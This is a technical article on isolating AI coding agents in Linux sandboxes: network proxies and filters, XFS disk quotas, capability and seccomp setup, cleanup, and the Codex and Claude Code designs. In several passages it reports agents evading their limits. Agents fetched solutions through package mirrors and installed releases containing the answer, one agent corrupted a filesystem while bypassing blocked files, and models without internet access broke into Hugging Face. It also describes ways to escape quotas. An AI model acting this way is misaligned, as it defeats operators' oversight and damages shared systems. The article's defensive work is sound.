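The page describes a mode meant to prevent this by excluding mail ports from pasta's `-T` and `-U` options, as if the exclusions filtered all outbound traffic. According to the pasta manual, however, these options only control forwarding from the sandbox's ports to the host's, and excluding some ports means forwarding all the others. If so, the agent could still reach a mail server elsewhere on the network, and the setting would expose the host's other loopback services to the agent.

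pasta can turn off TCP, UDP or ping as a whole, but it has no option to limit outbound connections to certain addresses or names. Even with the stricter command, the agent can connect to other machines on the local network. On a cloud server, it may also reach 169.254.169.254, where many providers offer credentials to the programs on the machine.

Ordinary firewall rules on the host may miss this traffic. In a mailing-list question titled *Is there any way to apply firewall rules to passt user mode*, notsyncing (2025) described a virtual machine that used passt, the version of the same program for virtual machines. The machine could still reach the local network after the user blocked its address in the host's firewall. Nobody replied, but the design explains why: the connections come from a program on the host and carry the host's address, so a rule for the virtual machine's address never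 matches.

An administrator can write firewall rules on the host that match pasta's user account or cgroup. A supervisor without root can instead add rules inside the sandbox's network namespace before the agent's shell starts. It must then start the shell without `CAP_NET_ADMIN` in that namespace, since the agent could otherwise delete the rules.

### A proxy and no interface

In the third method, the sandbox has only loopback. A proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs, runs on the host and listens on a Unix socket that the supervisor binds into the sandbox. The agent can ask the proxy for a connection but cannot send packets outside the sandbox directly.

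Most programs expect a proxy at a network address, so agent-sandbox also runs a small bridge inside the sandbox. In its `proxied` mode, the download works like this:

1. pip finds the proxy's address, 127.0.0.1:44889, in the environment variable `HTTPS_PROXY` and connects to it. The bridge is listening there and copies everything to the Unix socket.
2. pip asks for a connection to `pypi.org` on port 443.
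3. The proxy checks the name and port, looks up the address and checks that too.
4. If the request passes, the proxy connects to that address and copies the encrypted data in both directions.
5. pip makes a second request for `files.pythonhosted.org`, which goes through the same checks.

The proxy receives the name from pip, so it doesn't have to guess it from packets. It still has to check the address because whoever owns a domain can point it at 127.0.0.1 or at a machine on the local network. According to *Network filter*, agent-sandbox looks up each name once and connects to the address it checked, because the domain's owner could return a different address on a second lookup. It refuses loopback, private and link-local addresses, whatever exceptions the user has set. It also refuses unusual spellings such as 2130706433, which is 127.0.0.1 written as a single number.

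By default, agent-sandbox blocks a list of destinations and allows all others. For an agent that needs only a package index, it is safer to permit only specific destinations. Users can do this by blocking `*`, which matches everything, and adding exceptions. A proxy should also check that a hostname is permitted before resolving it, so that the agent can't send data out through DNS.

With this method, programs that don't support proxies can't connect, and `ping` and most programs that use UDP don't work. An agent can use SSH only if it configures SSH to go through the proxy. Each sandbox also needs a proxy and a bridge, which use about 25 MB of memory each, so 20 sandboxes use about 1 GB. For an agent that mainly downloads packages and calls web services, the proxy method is the best default of the three because a forgotten rule blocks access rather than allowing it.

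The proxy normally can't read the encrypted data, so it can't tell a download from an upload of stolen keys to the same server. If the sandbox trusts a certificate that the proxy controls, a supervisor can have the proxy decrypt the traffic and limit requests to certain paths and methods. But even a download request can carry some data in its URL.

### What a permitted service can provide

A network namespace enforces separation, but the supervisor's policy decides what an agent can do with a connection it is allowed to make. DeepSeek's platform sets this policy for each task. In the sample session that Huang and colleagues print, the rules permit PyPI and deny NPM, the main package index for JavaScript:

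`network_rules={"npm": False, "pypi": True}`

The platform enforces such rules with eBPF programs, small programs that the kernel runs at certain points, such as when a packet passes. Each sandbox has its own eBPF program, which rejects traffic whose IP address, port and protocol are not on the sandbox's list. The platform can change the list while the sandbox runs, for example to permit downloads during setup and block them once the task begins. DeepSeek also runs package mirrors behind shared virtual IP addresses, which give a filter like this a stable address to match.

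The agents also used package services to look for existing versions of the software they had to write. They fetched code from GitHub through Go module proxies, servers that keep copies of Go packages, so blocking GitHub's own addresses would not have stopped them. Other agents installed a newer release of a package that already contained the feature they were supposed to write. In both cases the network traffic looks like an ordinary package download. Huang and colleagues warn that checking the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended.

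Unlike a firewall rule, a package mirror can provide the version of a package that a task needs and withhold the next version, which contains the answer. To do this, it must offer only a fixed list of packages and versions. It must also refuse uploads and requests to fetch other files from the internet, or the agent could use it to get around the list.

Shared services can also have vulnerabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) point mainly to shared services that the models used to reach the internet and coordinate with each other, rather than to namespace isolation. A proxy or mirror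 that serves many sandboxes should therefore run with few privileges and have its own limits on where it can connect, in case an agent takes control of it.

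## How do XFS project quotas limit the disk a sandbox can use?

In the earlier example, everything the agent installs or downloads is stored in the overlay's writable layer, `/srv/job17/upper`, an ordinary directory on the host's disk. The mount namespace determines which paths lead to that disk, but it doesn't limit how much a process can store there. If the agent writes 500 GB, the other sandboxes on the disk may run out of space, and so may the host if it keeps its own files there.

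Linux also has user and group quotas, which limit the total size of the files each user or group owns, but they work poorly for sandboxes. With the map `0 100000 65536`, root in the sandbox can create files under 65,536 host user IDs, and a user quota limits each ID separately. If the limit is 10 GiB per ID, the agent could store 640 TiB. Files that the agent writes to the developer's project through an ID-mapped mount instead count toward the developer's own quota.

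Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, has a similar problem with pods, groups of containers that run together. According to its *Quotas for Ephemeral Storage*, a user or group quota would require a separate user or group ID for each pod, and might prevent programs in the pod from switching to another user. A project quota avoids both problems because it ignores who owns a file.

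### How XFS counts a project's files

Every file has an inode, a record of its owner, permissions, size and location on the disk. On XFS, the inode also contains a 32-bit project ID, which is normally 0. A directory can have a flag, `FS_XFLAG_PROJINHERIT`, that makes XFS copy the directory's project ID to everything created in it. New subdirectories get the flag too. So a supervisor only has to set the ID and the flag once, on an empty directory, and every file the agent later creates below it belongs to the project.

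For each project, XFS records the number of blocks and inodes in use, with a hard and a soft limit on each. A project can't normally exceed a hard limit. It can exceed a soft limit for a grace period, after which the kernel enforces the soft limit like a hard one. Red Hat's *Limiting storage space usage on XFS with quotas* explains that XFS updates these records through its journal. This helps keep them consistent with the files after a crash.

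XFS checks the limits before it sets space aside. The kernel source file for this step, which carries the copyright notice of Silicon Graphics, the company that created XFS, shows the order:

1. The kernel locks the project's record, so that two processes can't both claim the last free blocks.
2. It adds the requested blocks to the project's total, which includes blocks already promised to earlier writes.
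3. If the sum exceeds the hard limit, it refuses the request.
4. If the sum exceeds only the soft limit, it issues a warning and continues, unless the grace period has expired.
5. It makes the same comparison for inodes.
6. It adds the request to the total and lets the operation proceed.

Linux usually holds new data in memory and chooses its place on the disk later. XFS reserves the space at the time of the write, so a write that would exceed the limit fails immediately. Usage can still go slightly above the limit because, according to comments in the source code, XFS deliberately skips the reservation for some small amounts of space.

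The check applies to root as well as ordinary users, and holding the capability `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE` does not bypass it. The main exception is project 0, which has no limit. An administrator can set a default limit, which XFS applies to any other project that has no limit of its own. This guards against a supervisor failing to set one.

### A 10 GiB limit for one sandbox

Suppose the host has a separate XFS disk for sandboxes. These commands, run as root on the host, give job 17 its own project:

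```sh
mount -o pquota /dev/nvme1n1 /srv

mkdir /srv/job17
xfs_quota -x -c 'project -s -p /srv/job17 1017' /srv
xfs_quota -x -c 'limit -p bhard=10g ihard=500000 1017' /srv

mkdir /srv/job17/upper /srv/job17/work /srv/job17/root
chown 100000:100000 /srv/job17/upper /srv/job17/work
```

The `pquota` mount option makes XFS count each project's disk usage and enforce its limits, while `pqnoenforce` turns on only the counting. The first `xfs_quota` command assigns project ID 1017 and sets the inherit flag, and the second sets the hard limits. The supervisor creates the subdirectories last, so they inherit the ID.

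The overlay's upper and work directories must be in the same project. When the agent first changes a file from the image, the kernel builds the copy in `work` and then moves it to `upper`. XFS rejects the move if the two directories have different project IDs.

Programs set XFS quota limits through the `quotactl` system call in units of 512 bytes, so a 10 GiB limit is 20,971,520 units. XFS normally uses blocks of 4,096 bytes, so the same limit is 2,621,440 blocks. Suppose the project has used or reserved 2,621,430 blocks and a program in the sandbox appends 64 KiB to a file. The write needs 16 more blocks, which would bring the total to 2,621,446, or 6 over the limit. XFS first tries to free space that it had set aside for growing files. If that isn't enough, the write fails and the file's existing data is unchanged.

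The inode limit matters because even empty files take up disk space. Each one needs an inode, which usually occupies 512 bytes on XFS and doesn't count toward any project's block limit. Ten million empty files would use about 5 GB, but a limit of 500,000 inodes keeps this to about 256 MB.

If the agent runs `df /`, it sees a 10 GiB disk, because XFS reports a project directory as if it were a separate filesystem. Package installers that check for free space therefore get the amount left under the quota.

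### Which error the agent sees

In current kernels, a write that exceeds a project quota fails with `ENOSPC`, "No space left on device", according to the source code from Silicon Graphics. User and group quotas return `EDQUOT`, "Disk quota exceeded". *XFS Disk Isolator in Mesos Containerizer*, from the documentation of the retired cluster manager Apache Mesos, instead lists `EDQUOT` as the error for project quotas.

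Sandeen (2020), in *xfs*, explains that XFS developers meant a project to behave like a small filesystem, so running out of quota should look like running out of disk. Writing data past the limit already returned `ENOSPC`, but creating a file returned `EDQUOT`, because the code for creating files left out the flag that selected the error. In his example, a project has a limit of three inodes. The directory and two files use them up, and creating a third file fails with "Disk quota exceeded". His patch made the error depend on the type of quota instead of the flag. He also fixed the opposite mistake for group quotas in a companion patch, and both patches have been in the kernel since version 5.8.

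`ENOSPC` is convenient because programs often already handle a full disk, but the supervisor can't tell from the error alone whether the sandbox has reached its own limit or the whole disk is full. To find out, the supervisor can compare the project's usage with its limit, for example with `xfs_quota -x -c 'report -p' /srv`.

### Moved, linked, deleted and shared files

A hard link is a second name for an existing file. If the agent could link a file from another project into its own tree, it could keep the data there while the file still counted toward the other project's quota. To prevent this, XFS does not allow a hard link in a directory with the inherit flag if the file's project ID differs from the directory's. It applies the same rule to renames and returns `EXDEV`, the error for a move between two filesystems. The `mv` command then copies the file and deletes the original, so the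 new copy counts toward the destination directory's project.

The rule covers only files that enter such a directory. If the supervisor moves a finished result from `/srv/job17` to a directory that is on the same disk but doesn't have the flag, the rename succeeds and the file keeps project ID 1017. The old file would then count toward the quota of any later sandbox with that ID. The supervisor should copy results out, or change their project ID, before it uses the ID again.

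A directory also takes up disk blocks, and adding a name to it can require another block. According to a Linux kernel commit, *xfs*, XFS used to reserve no quota for this growth during a rename, so an unprivileged program could exceed its limit. The fix added the reservation.

Deleting a file doesn't free its space while a process still has the file open. `du` misses the file because it no longer has a name, but XFS keeps counting its blocks toward the project until the last file descriptor closes.

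Shared data can make a project's counted usage larger than the disk space it takes up. XFS can copy a file quickly by letting both copies use the same extents, which are contiguous runs of blocks, until one of them changes. Each copy counts in full toward its project. For example, if the image and the writable layer are on the same XFS disk, the overlay can use this kind of copy when the agent opens a 2 GB log for writing. The copy takes up almost no extra disk space, but the project's usage grows by 2 GB. This error is on the safe side, but the projects' totals can add up to more than the space in use.

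### How container systems use project quotas

Docker, Mesos and Kubernetes all use project quotas, but with different limits and responses:

| System | What gets a project ID | Block limits | What happens on excess use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | A container's writable layer | Hard and soft limits both equal the requested size | Writes fail |
| Mesos, with enforcement | A container's sandbox directory | Hard and soft limits both set | Writes fail and the task continues |
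| Mesos, with killing | The same directory | Soft limit equals the requested size; hard limit is 10 MB higher | Mesos kills the container at its next check |
| Kubernetes | A pod's `emptyDir` volumes | Too high to reach | Kubernetes evicts the pod after measuring its use |

Docker's *projectquota.go* follows almost the same steps as the example. It gives the container's directory the next free project ID, sets the inherit flag and divides the requested size by 512 to get the limit. When Docker starts, it checks existing container directories for IDs already in use, so that two containers don't share one. It sets no inode limit, so containers can create huge numbers of empty files. The code also turns quotas off if Docker runs in a user namespace, because it can't create the device file it needs for the disk there.

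Mesos assigned project IDs from a range that the administrator reserved. It made an ID available again only after deleting the old sandbox directory, so that old files didn't count toward a new container's quota. In its killing mode, Mesos set the hard limit 10 MB above the soft limit so that it could detect when a container exceeded the soft limit and end it. If the two limits were equal, a full container would stay at the limit and its programs would keep failing.

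Kubernetes uses project quotas only to measure. They apply to `emptyDir` volumes, which are scratch directories that last as long as their pod, and leave the containers' writable layers to the container runtime. Before project quotas, Kubernetes measured these volumes about once a minute by running `du` and `find`. The proposal lists three faults in that method:

- It is slow, because it has to visit every file.
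- It misses files that a program has deleted but still holds open. A short script in the proposal uses this to fill a disk that `du` reports as nearly empty.
- It acts too late. On a fast solid-state disk, a pod can write 50 GB or more between two checks.

The proposal also reports a benchmark with about 8.4 million small files. On XFS, `du` took 12 seconds just after the test created them and more than 100 seconds after the disk was unmounted and mounted again. Reading the total from the quota record took less than 0.01 seconds each time. However, with quotas turned on, creating the files took 4% longer (435 seconds instead of 419) and deleting them took 23% longer (196 seconds instead of 160).

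Project quotas fix the first two faults, but only an enforced limit fixes the third. Kubernetes does not yet enforce quota limits, so a pod can still write a lot of data before the next check. For an untrusted agent, the hard limit is the main reason to use project quotas.

If a sandbox has several writable directories, the supervisor can put them in one project or several. With a separate 10 GiB limit on each of four directories, the agent can store up to 40 GiB. Giving all four the same project ID limits their combined size to 10 GiB, but quota reports then show only their total usage.

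### A limit does not reserve space

A quota limits how much space a sandbox may use but doesn't reserve that space for it. On a 2 TiB disk, 400 sandboxes with limits of 10 GiB each could try to use up to 4,000 GiB, but the disk holds only 2,048 GiB. If each sandbox used an average of 5.12 GiB, the disk would be full with most of them far below their limits. Every further write would then fail, even from a sandbox that had used only 1 GiB.

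XFS used to report a project's unused quota as available space, even when the disk had less space free. A Linux kernel commit, *xfs*, describes a 20 GB disk with 345 MB left, on which `df` showed 2.0 GB available in a project directory. The kernel now also takes the disk's free space into account, but other sandboxes can use up that space at any time.

To guarantee each sandbox its 10 GiB, the supervisor could run at most 204 of them on that disk. Most operators would consider this wasteful, and figures from DeepSeek suggest that sandboxes can need much less space. In a test by Huang and colleagues, 8,192 containers on ten machines wrote about 700 GB per machine, or less than 1 GB per container, including data that was later deleted. One production machine has run at least 3,200 containers. If it had 5.8 TB of local storage, like the test machines, an equal share would be only 1.8 GB per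 container.

Averages can be misleading, however, because agents on one machine often do similar work at the same time. A typical training task on DeepSeek's platform creates thousands of sandboxes in a short burst. If the task involves a large build, many of them may need their full quota at once. When the quotas add up to more than the disk's capacity, the supervisor should monitor free space and stop creating sandboxes well before the disk fills. Keeping the host's files on another disk limits the damage if the supervisor reacts too late.

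### What can escape the limit

The quota works only if the agent can't move its files to another project. In the initial user namespace, even an unprivileged process can change the project ID of any file it owns, although Kubernetes' proposal says at one point that it can't. The process can also set the ID to 0, which has no limit. In any other user namespace, the kernel rejects changes to the ID and to the inherit flag, even from root in the sandbox.

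For this reason, Kubernetes now uses project quotas only for pods with their own user namespace and falls back to `du` and `find` for the rest. Docker containers use the host's user namespace by default, so their quotas protect well against runaway programs but poorly against a hostile agent. The same restriction prevents an agent from using project quotas for sandboxes it creates. Projects also can't nest the way cgroups do, because a file has only one project ID.

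Without a user namespace, the supervisor has to block the system calls that change project IDs. The older one is `ioctl`, a general-purpose call for operations on files and devices. A seccomp filter can recognize the `ioctl` request that changes project IDs because the request number is in a register. Linux 6.17 added a second call, `file_setattr`, so a filter that blocks only the `ioctl` request no longer protects the quota.

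Linux developers added `file_setattr` partly because of special files, such as named pipes, sockets and device files. The `ioctl` request needs an open file, and opening a special file reaches the pipe or device behind it instead of the filesystem. When an administrator assigned a project to an existing directory tree, the special files in it therefore kept project ID 0. They contain no data, so this barely affected the block count, but the inode count was wrong and some renames failed. The new call takes a path, so it doesn't need to open the file. A sandbox that starts with an empty directory avoids the problem, because new special files inherit the project ID.

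Several kinds of data never reach the project's account:

- **Shared directories.** The agent can fill the developer's disk through `/workspace`, because the project directory bound there is outside `/srv/job17`. A separate clone inside `/srv/job17` counts toward the quota.
- **Files in memory.** A tmpfs, or in-memory filesystem, counts toward the cgroup's `memory.max` instead. If the kernel moves its contents to swap, they take up disk space that belongs to no project. DeepSeek's platform deliberately moves the memory of paused containers to swap, so a host that does this has to plan for that space separately.
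- **Logs that the supervisor writes.** XFS charges a write to the project of the file, whichever process makes it. If the log is outside the sandbox's directory, the agent can make it grow without using any of its quota.

DeepSeek's platform kept the runaway `yes` output in a log of this kind so that users could fetch it later. A limit on the agent's own directory would not have stopped a log stored elsewhere from growing.

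Moving the log into the sandbox's project would count it toward the quota, but a full project could then prevent the supervisor from recording why a command failed. Kubernetes' proposal mentions a concern that a container might even be unable to exit. It suggests leaving logs out of the quota or giving them a separate, unenforced one, and does not treat unlimited logs as a serious risk because the container runtime can limit them in other ways. The DeepSeek case shows that somebody has to set that other limit. A supervisor can save, say, the first and last 10 MB of each command's output, and read and discard the rest so that the command doesn't stall.

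A quota also doesn't protect the filesystem from damage. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that was looking for answers to its task in files the platform had blocked. It tried to get around the block with a specialized XFS operation, which corrupted the filesystem's metadata and caused XFS to shut the filesystem down. The shutdown stops access to prevent further damage, so it affects every sandbox that stores files there, whatever its quota. A filter that permits only the `ioctl` requests the agent's programs need reduces this risk, and dividing the sandboxes among several filesystems limits how many one shutdown can affect.

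### ext4 quotas and fixed-size disk images

The ext4 filesystem has had project quotas since early 2016, with the same project IDs and inheritance. They take more preparation because they are off by default, and an administrator normally has to turn them on when creating the filesystem. At the limit, ext4 returns `EDQUOT`, which may explain some of the disagreement about XFS. On ext4, a process with `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE` in the initial user namespace can exceed a hard limit, so XFS is the better choice if the sandbox's root is also root on the host, as long as the supervisor prevents changes to project IDs.

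Another way to limit disk use is to give each sandbox a fixed-size file that contains a filesystem. The host mounts the file through a loop device, which makes a file behave like a disk. The agent can't store more than the file can hold, even if it changes project IDs inside the filesystem.

The weaknesses depend on how the supervisor creates the image. If it allocates all 10 GiB in advance, the space is reserved, but only 204 images fit on the 2 TiB disk. If it creates a sparse file, which takes up space only as data arrives, the disk can again run out of space, with worse consequences than under a quota. In a test described in the Kubernetes proposal, a program's writes to such an image appeared to succeed but failed later, when the kernel copied the data to the disk, leaving an incomplete file.

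Forcing every write to reach the disk immediately made the error appear on time, but writing 64 MB in 1 KB pieces then took 140 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds on an ordinary partition. (The proposal's table swaps the column headings for the two loop setups, but its text makes clear which was slow.) Project quotas avoid this trade-off for containers. A microVM needs a virtual disk anyway because it runs its own kernel, and DeepSeek's microVMs keep their writable layers on ext4 disks of this kind.

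## How do these features combine in a working agent sandbox?

Suppose an agent asks to run a project's test suite, and the supervisor creates job 17, the one from the earlier examples. The supervisor prepares the resources on the host, and a child process finishes the setup inside the new namespaces. The child runs only the supervisor's code until `execve` replaces that code with the agent's.

The supervisor's part has six steps:

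1. It picks an unused project ID, 1017, sets the block and inode limits, and tags the empty directory `/srv/job17` with the ID and the inherit flag.
2. It creates the directories of the writable layer there and gives them to user 100000.
3. It creates a cgroup and writes `memory.max`, `cpu.max` and `pids.max`.
4. It starts the network proxy, which listens on a Unix socket.
5. It calls `clone3`, which starts the child in its namespaces and its cgroup.
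6. It writes the user and group ID maps and wakes the child.

If the sandbox uses a virtual Ethernet pair instead of a proxy, the supervisor adds it between steps 5 and 6, because the commands need the child's PID. The supervisor should set the firewall rules before it adds the interface.

The child then runs a longer version of the code in the `clone3` example:

```c
if (pid == 0) {
    wait_for_id_maps();
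    become_root();
    set_up_files();              /* also binds the proxy's socket */
    loopback_up();               /* needs CAP_NET_ADMIN */
    close_range(3, ~0U, 0);      /* keep input, output and errors */
    drop_capabilities();
    prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
    install_filter();            /* the seccomp filter */
    execve("/sbin/sandbox-init", argv, clean_env);
    _exit(127);
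}
```

`sandbox-init` stands for the small init program that runs as process 1 and starts the agent's command. The three descriptors that stay open should be pipes to the supervisor. If they were connected to the developer's terminal, a sandboxed program might be able to insert text there as if the developer had typed it.

When the child reaches `drop_capabilities`, it still has every capability in its user namespace. A package manager needs a few of them, such as `CAP_CHOWN` and `CAP_SETUID`, but the agent should lose `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` and `CAP_NET_ADMIN`. The child has to remove these capabilities from both its current set and its bounding set, which is the upper limit on what it can gain. This is because when a process with user ID 0 calls `execve`, the kernel normally restores every capability in the bounding set. Removing capabilities from the bounding set requires `CAP_SETPCAP`, so the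 child gives that one up last.

The `no_new_privs` flag makes later `execve` calls ignore setuid bits and file capabilities. Children inherit the flag, and no process can remove it. A process without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` must have the flag set before it can install a seccomp filter. Otherwise, an ordinary user could run a setuid program under a filter that blocks its attempt to give up root but returns success, so the program would continue as root.

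### Two swaps that break isolation

Many mistakes in this order only produce an error, but the dangerous ones leave a sandbox that still seems to work. If the child drops `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` before it builds the mount tree, the first mount fails. If it drops that capability and then installs the seccomp filter before setting `no_new_privs`, the kernel returns `EACCES`. Developers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, moved the `no_new_privs` step earlier to avoid such permission errors, according to a Codex commit message.

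If the setup code calls `close_range` before building the mount tree, the agent's command inherits any descriptors that the setup code opens later and forgets to close, such as one for the project directory it is about to attach. A descriptor for a host directory would give the command access to host files that `pivot_root` had made unreachable.

A supervisor that sets the project ID through a system call, as Docker does, needs to tag the parent directory before creating the writable layer inside it. The call tags only the directory it names, and XFS copies the ID only to files and directories created afterwards. If `upper` and `work` already exist, they stay in project 0, which has no limit, so the agent can fill the disk while the quota report shows job 17 using almost nothing. The `xfs_quota` command avoids this problem by also tagging existing files and directories.

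Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that setting up a sandbox in so many separate steps is fragile, because a process could fork after the supervisor creates a cgroup but before it moves the process there, and a failure halfway leaves a partial setup behind. They propose a new system call, `branch()`, that would create the process, its copy of the files and its isolation together. In the sequence above, `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP` and the waiting child already prevent the race, but the supervisor still has to clean up after a partial failure. If `clone3` fails, it has to undo steps 1 to 4.

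Testing the finished sandbox from inside also helps, because a setting can be configured but not enforced. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that runs sandboxes for agent training at Amazon. In one check, all six pods labeled to deny outbound traffic could reach the internet, because only a patched version of the service installed the rules that enforce the label. The service now refuses the label unless it also installs the rules. On a single host, the supervisor can read `/proc/<pid>/status` to check the process's capabilities, its `no_new_privs` flag and whether it has a seccomp filter, and then try a connection that should fail.

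### What seccomp filters and Landlock add

Namespaces determine which resources a system call can reach, but the call still runs kernel code. A seccomp filter can block the call before that code runs. For each call, the filter returns an action: allow the call, return an error, kill the process or refer the call to a supervisor. The filter has to check the processor architecture as well as the call's number and arguments, because the same number can mean a different call in 32-bit mode. Child processes inherit the filter, and no process can remove it. A process can add more filters, but they can only tighten the restrictions.

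The earlier sections mentioned several calls that an agent's filter should refuse. Together with a few others, they make a useful starting list:

| Calls | Reason to refuse them |
|---|---|
| `unshare`, `setns`, `clone` with namespace flags | A new user namespace gives the agent new capabilities |
| `clone3` (with the error `ENOSYS`) | The filter can't read its flags |
| `mount`, `pivot_root`, `open_tree`, `move_mount`, `mount_setattr` | They change the file tree |
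| `ioctl` requests and `file_setattr` calls that set project IDs | Without a user namespace, they bypass the quota |
| `socket` for virtual-machine sockets | Older kernels don't isolate them |
| `io_uring_setup` | Programs can then start file and network operations that the filter never sees |
| `bpf`, `perf_event_open`, `userfaultfd` | Ordinary programs rarely need this kernel code |

A filter that lists permitted calls and leaves these out is safer than one that lists only forbidden calls, because the second kind lets through each new system call that Linux adds.

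A filter can permit or refuse `openat`, but it can't identify the file being opened because it can't follow the path's address into memory. Landlock can, because it checks access after the kernel has found the file. A process first creates a ruleset listing the rights to control, such as writing and executing. It then adds rules that grant some of those rights below chosen directories, and applies the ruleset to itself. The kernel denies any controlled right that no rule grants. Child processes inherit the restriction, and an ordinary process needs only to set `no_new_privs` before applying it.

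For job 17, Landlock could keep `/tools` read-only. The mount setting already does that, but a process that regained `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the sandbox could undo that setting, but not a Landlock rule. A process under Landlock's file rules can't mount anything, so the child has to apply the rules after `set_up_files`. They don't affect files that are already open. In the version that Linux 6.12 introduced, a process can still look up the size and owner of a file it may not read, so Landlock can't replace a mount namespace when even file names must stay secret.

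### Timeout and removal

The supervisor waits on the pidfd with a time limit, say ten minutes. When the limit passes, it sends `SIGTERM`, allows a few seconds and then sends `SIGKILL`, which ends process 1 and everything else in the PID namespace. The supervisor then removes the rest:

1. It reads `memory.events`, `pids.events` and the quota report to find out whether the job hit a limit.
2. It copies the results out.
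3. It stops the proxy, or deletes the firewall rules.
4. It deletes `/srv/job17` and the cgroup.
5. It checks that project 1017 uses no blocks and no inodes, and clears the limits.

The mount namespace needs no step of its own, because it normally disappears with the last process, and the overlay with it.

Copying the results is the risky step, because the agent controls the files in the writable layer. It could leave `report.txt` as a symbolic link to `/etc/shadow`. A supervisor that followed the link as root on the host would copy the host's password hashes into the results. As with mount points, the supervisor should open the file with `openat2` and refuse symbolic links.

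If the check in step 5 finds blocks or inodes in use, some process still has a deleted file open, or somebody moved a file out of the directory without changing its project ID. The supervisor shouldn't reuse the ID until it has found the cause. It could also never reuse project IDs, since they have 32 bits. Sandman created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, and at that rate one disk would take about 53 years to run out of IDs, although XFS keeps a small quota record for each ID. User IDs run out much sooner because there are only about 65,000 ranges of 65,536. The supervisor has to reuse those ranges, and any file that an old sandbox left elsewhere on the host would then belong to a user in the new one.

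A supervisor crash is harder to handle because `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL` ends the processes but leaves the directory, the cgroup and any firewall rules. The supervisor should record each job's name and IDs on disk before step 1 of the setup, so that when it restarts it can remove whatever belongs to jobs that are no longer running.

Large systems lose track of sandboxes in a similar way. In Sandman, a caller could give up while Kubernetes was still creating its pod. The pod then started with nobody waiting for it, and a retry created another. In a stress test by Yan and colleagues, 5,904 pods remained until garbage collection removed them at the end, and at the peak there were at least 4,181 more pods than agents. Sandman now finishes creating a pod even if its caller has given up, then deletes the pod or keeps it for another caller. It also retries each deletion until Kubernetes confirms it.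 After these changes, a test that cancelled callers during 300 pod creations left no pods behind.

An agent usually runs many commands in one sandbox, so a single command that hangs shouldn't end the whole job. Sandman kills the command's process group and continues to read its output, keeping only a limited amount. A background process that has left the group with `setsid` survives. To kill such processes too, a supervisor can start each command in its own cgroup under the job's and write to that cgroup's `cgroup.kill`.

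Creating a fresh sandbox for each task is usually simpler than reusing one, because with an overlay filesystem, deleting the writable layer restores all the image's files at once. Reusing a sandbox requires undoing the previous task's changes, and Yan and colleagues found that `git reset` and `git clean` don't restore everything. Sandman records the state of the repository, installed packages, home directories, time zone and running processes, among other things, and deletes the pod if it can't restore them. Even so, it reuses a pod at most eight times, and only for grading.

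### SWE-MiniSandbox

Real designs leave out parts of this sequence, often because setup takes time. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) describes a sandbox for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many programming tasks and is rewarded for attempts that pass the tests. For each attempt, the program creates a mount namespace and binds system directories, including `/root`, `/mnt` and `/dev`, into a private directory. It then copies the project and its Python environment there and calls `chroot`. The paper doesn't describe a PID namespace, a user namespace or a seccomp filter, and it presents leaving out cgroups as a way to reduce overhead.

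On SWE-smith, a set of 50,000 tasks, it reportedly used 13.5 GB of disk space instead of the 295 GB needed for containers, or about 5%. This comparison may overstate the saving, because only about 20,000 of the tasks were kept, those that installed with default commands. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it used 89 GB instead of 605 GB, or 15%. In both cases, most of the saving seems to come from storing compressed Python environments of about 100 MB instead of complete container images, and a container system could do something similar.

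The paper also reports how long each sandbox took to prepare. MiniSandbox ran on a machine with eight B200 GPUs and was limited to 32 processor cores, while Docker ran on a separate server with 32 cores.

| Sandboxes at once | Machines | MiniSandbox | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 11 s | 67 s |
| 128 | 1 | 20 s | 87 s |
| 256 | 1 | 116 s | 124 s |
| 256 | 2 | 21 s | 114 s |

At 256 sandboxes on one machine, the advantage almost disappeared, and the attempts themselves took longer than with Docker (an average of 551 seconds versus 431). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contention for the disk and processor.

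They describe the design as less suitable for untrusted or malicious code, and its construction supports this. A process that keeps `CAP_SYS_CHROOT` can leave a `chroot`, binding the host's `/dev` brings the host's device files into the sandbox, and without a PID namespace, one attempt may be able to kill another's processes. When the operator chooses the training tasks, accidents are the more likely problem, but DeepSeek's experience suggests that agents in training also look for ways around their limits.

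### The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code

Coding agents on a developer's own machine need a sandbox that starts quickly and works without root. On Linux, both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use bubblewrap, a small program that creates namespaces and mounts according to its command line. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the default for Codex as "bwrap plus seccomp", `bwrap` being the name of bubblewrap's command. A simplified version of what Codex asks for, based on an early README for its Linux sandbox, looks like this:

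```sh
bwrap --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /home/dev/project /home/dev/project \
      --ro-bind /home/dev/project/.git /home/dev/project/.git \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      npm test
```

This mounts the whole host filesystem read-only, then the project writable, then `.git` read-only again. Bubblewrap performs the mounts in the order given, so if the `.git` line came before the project line, the writable mount would cover it and the agent could change the Git hooks. Codex also sets `no_new_privs` and adds a seccomp filter that restricts networking. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex looks for `bwrap` only outside the current working directory, so a project can't supply a fake one.

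Claude Code restricts file access in a similar way. According to Anthropic, commands can by default write to the working directory and a temporary directory but can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. Users can block reads of particular files or of their home directory. Claude Code makes only the hooks and configuration in `.git` read-only, so the agent can still commit inside the sandbox, which the Codex rule prevents.

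Codex gives commands no network access by default, while Claude Code puts them in an empty network namespace and, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes, lets them reach the outside only through a Unix socket to a proxy on the host. The proxy checks domain names against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. An optional seccomp filter stops commands from using other Unix sockets. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, and Anthropic warns that a program might therefore state an allowed name and reach a different server behind it.

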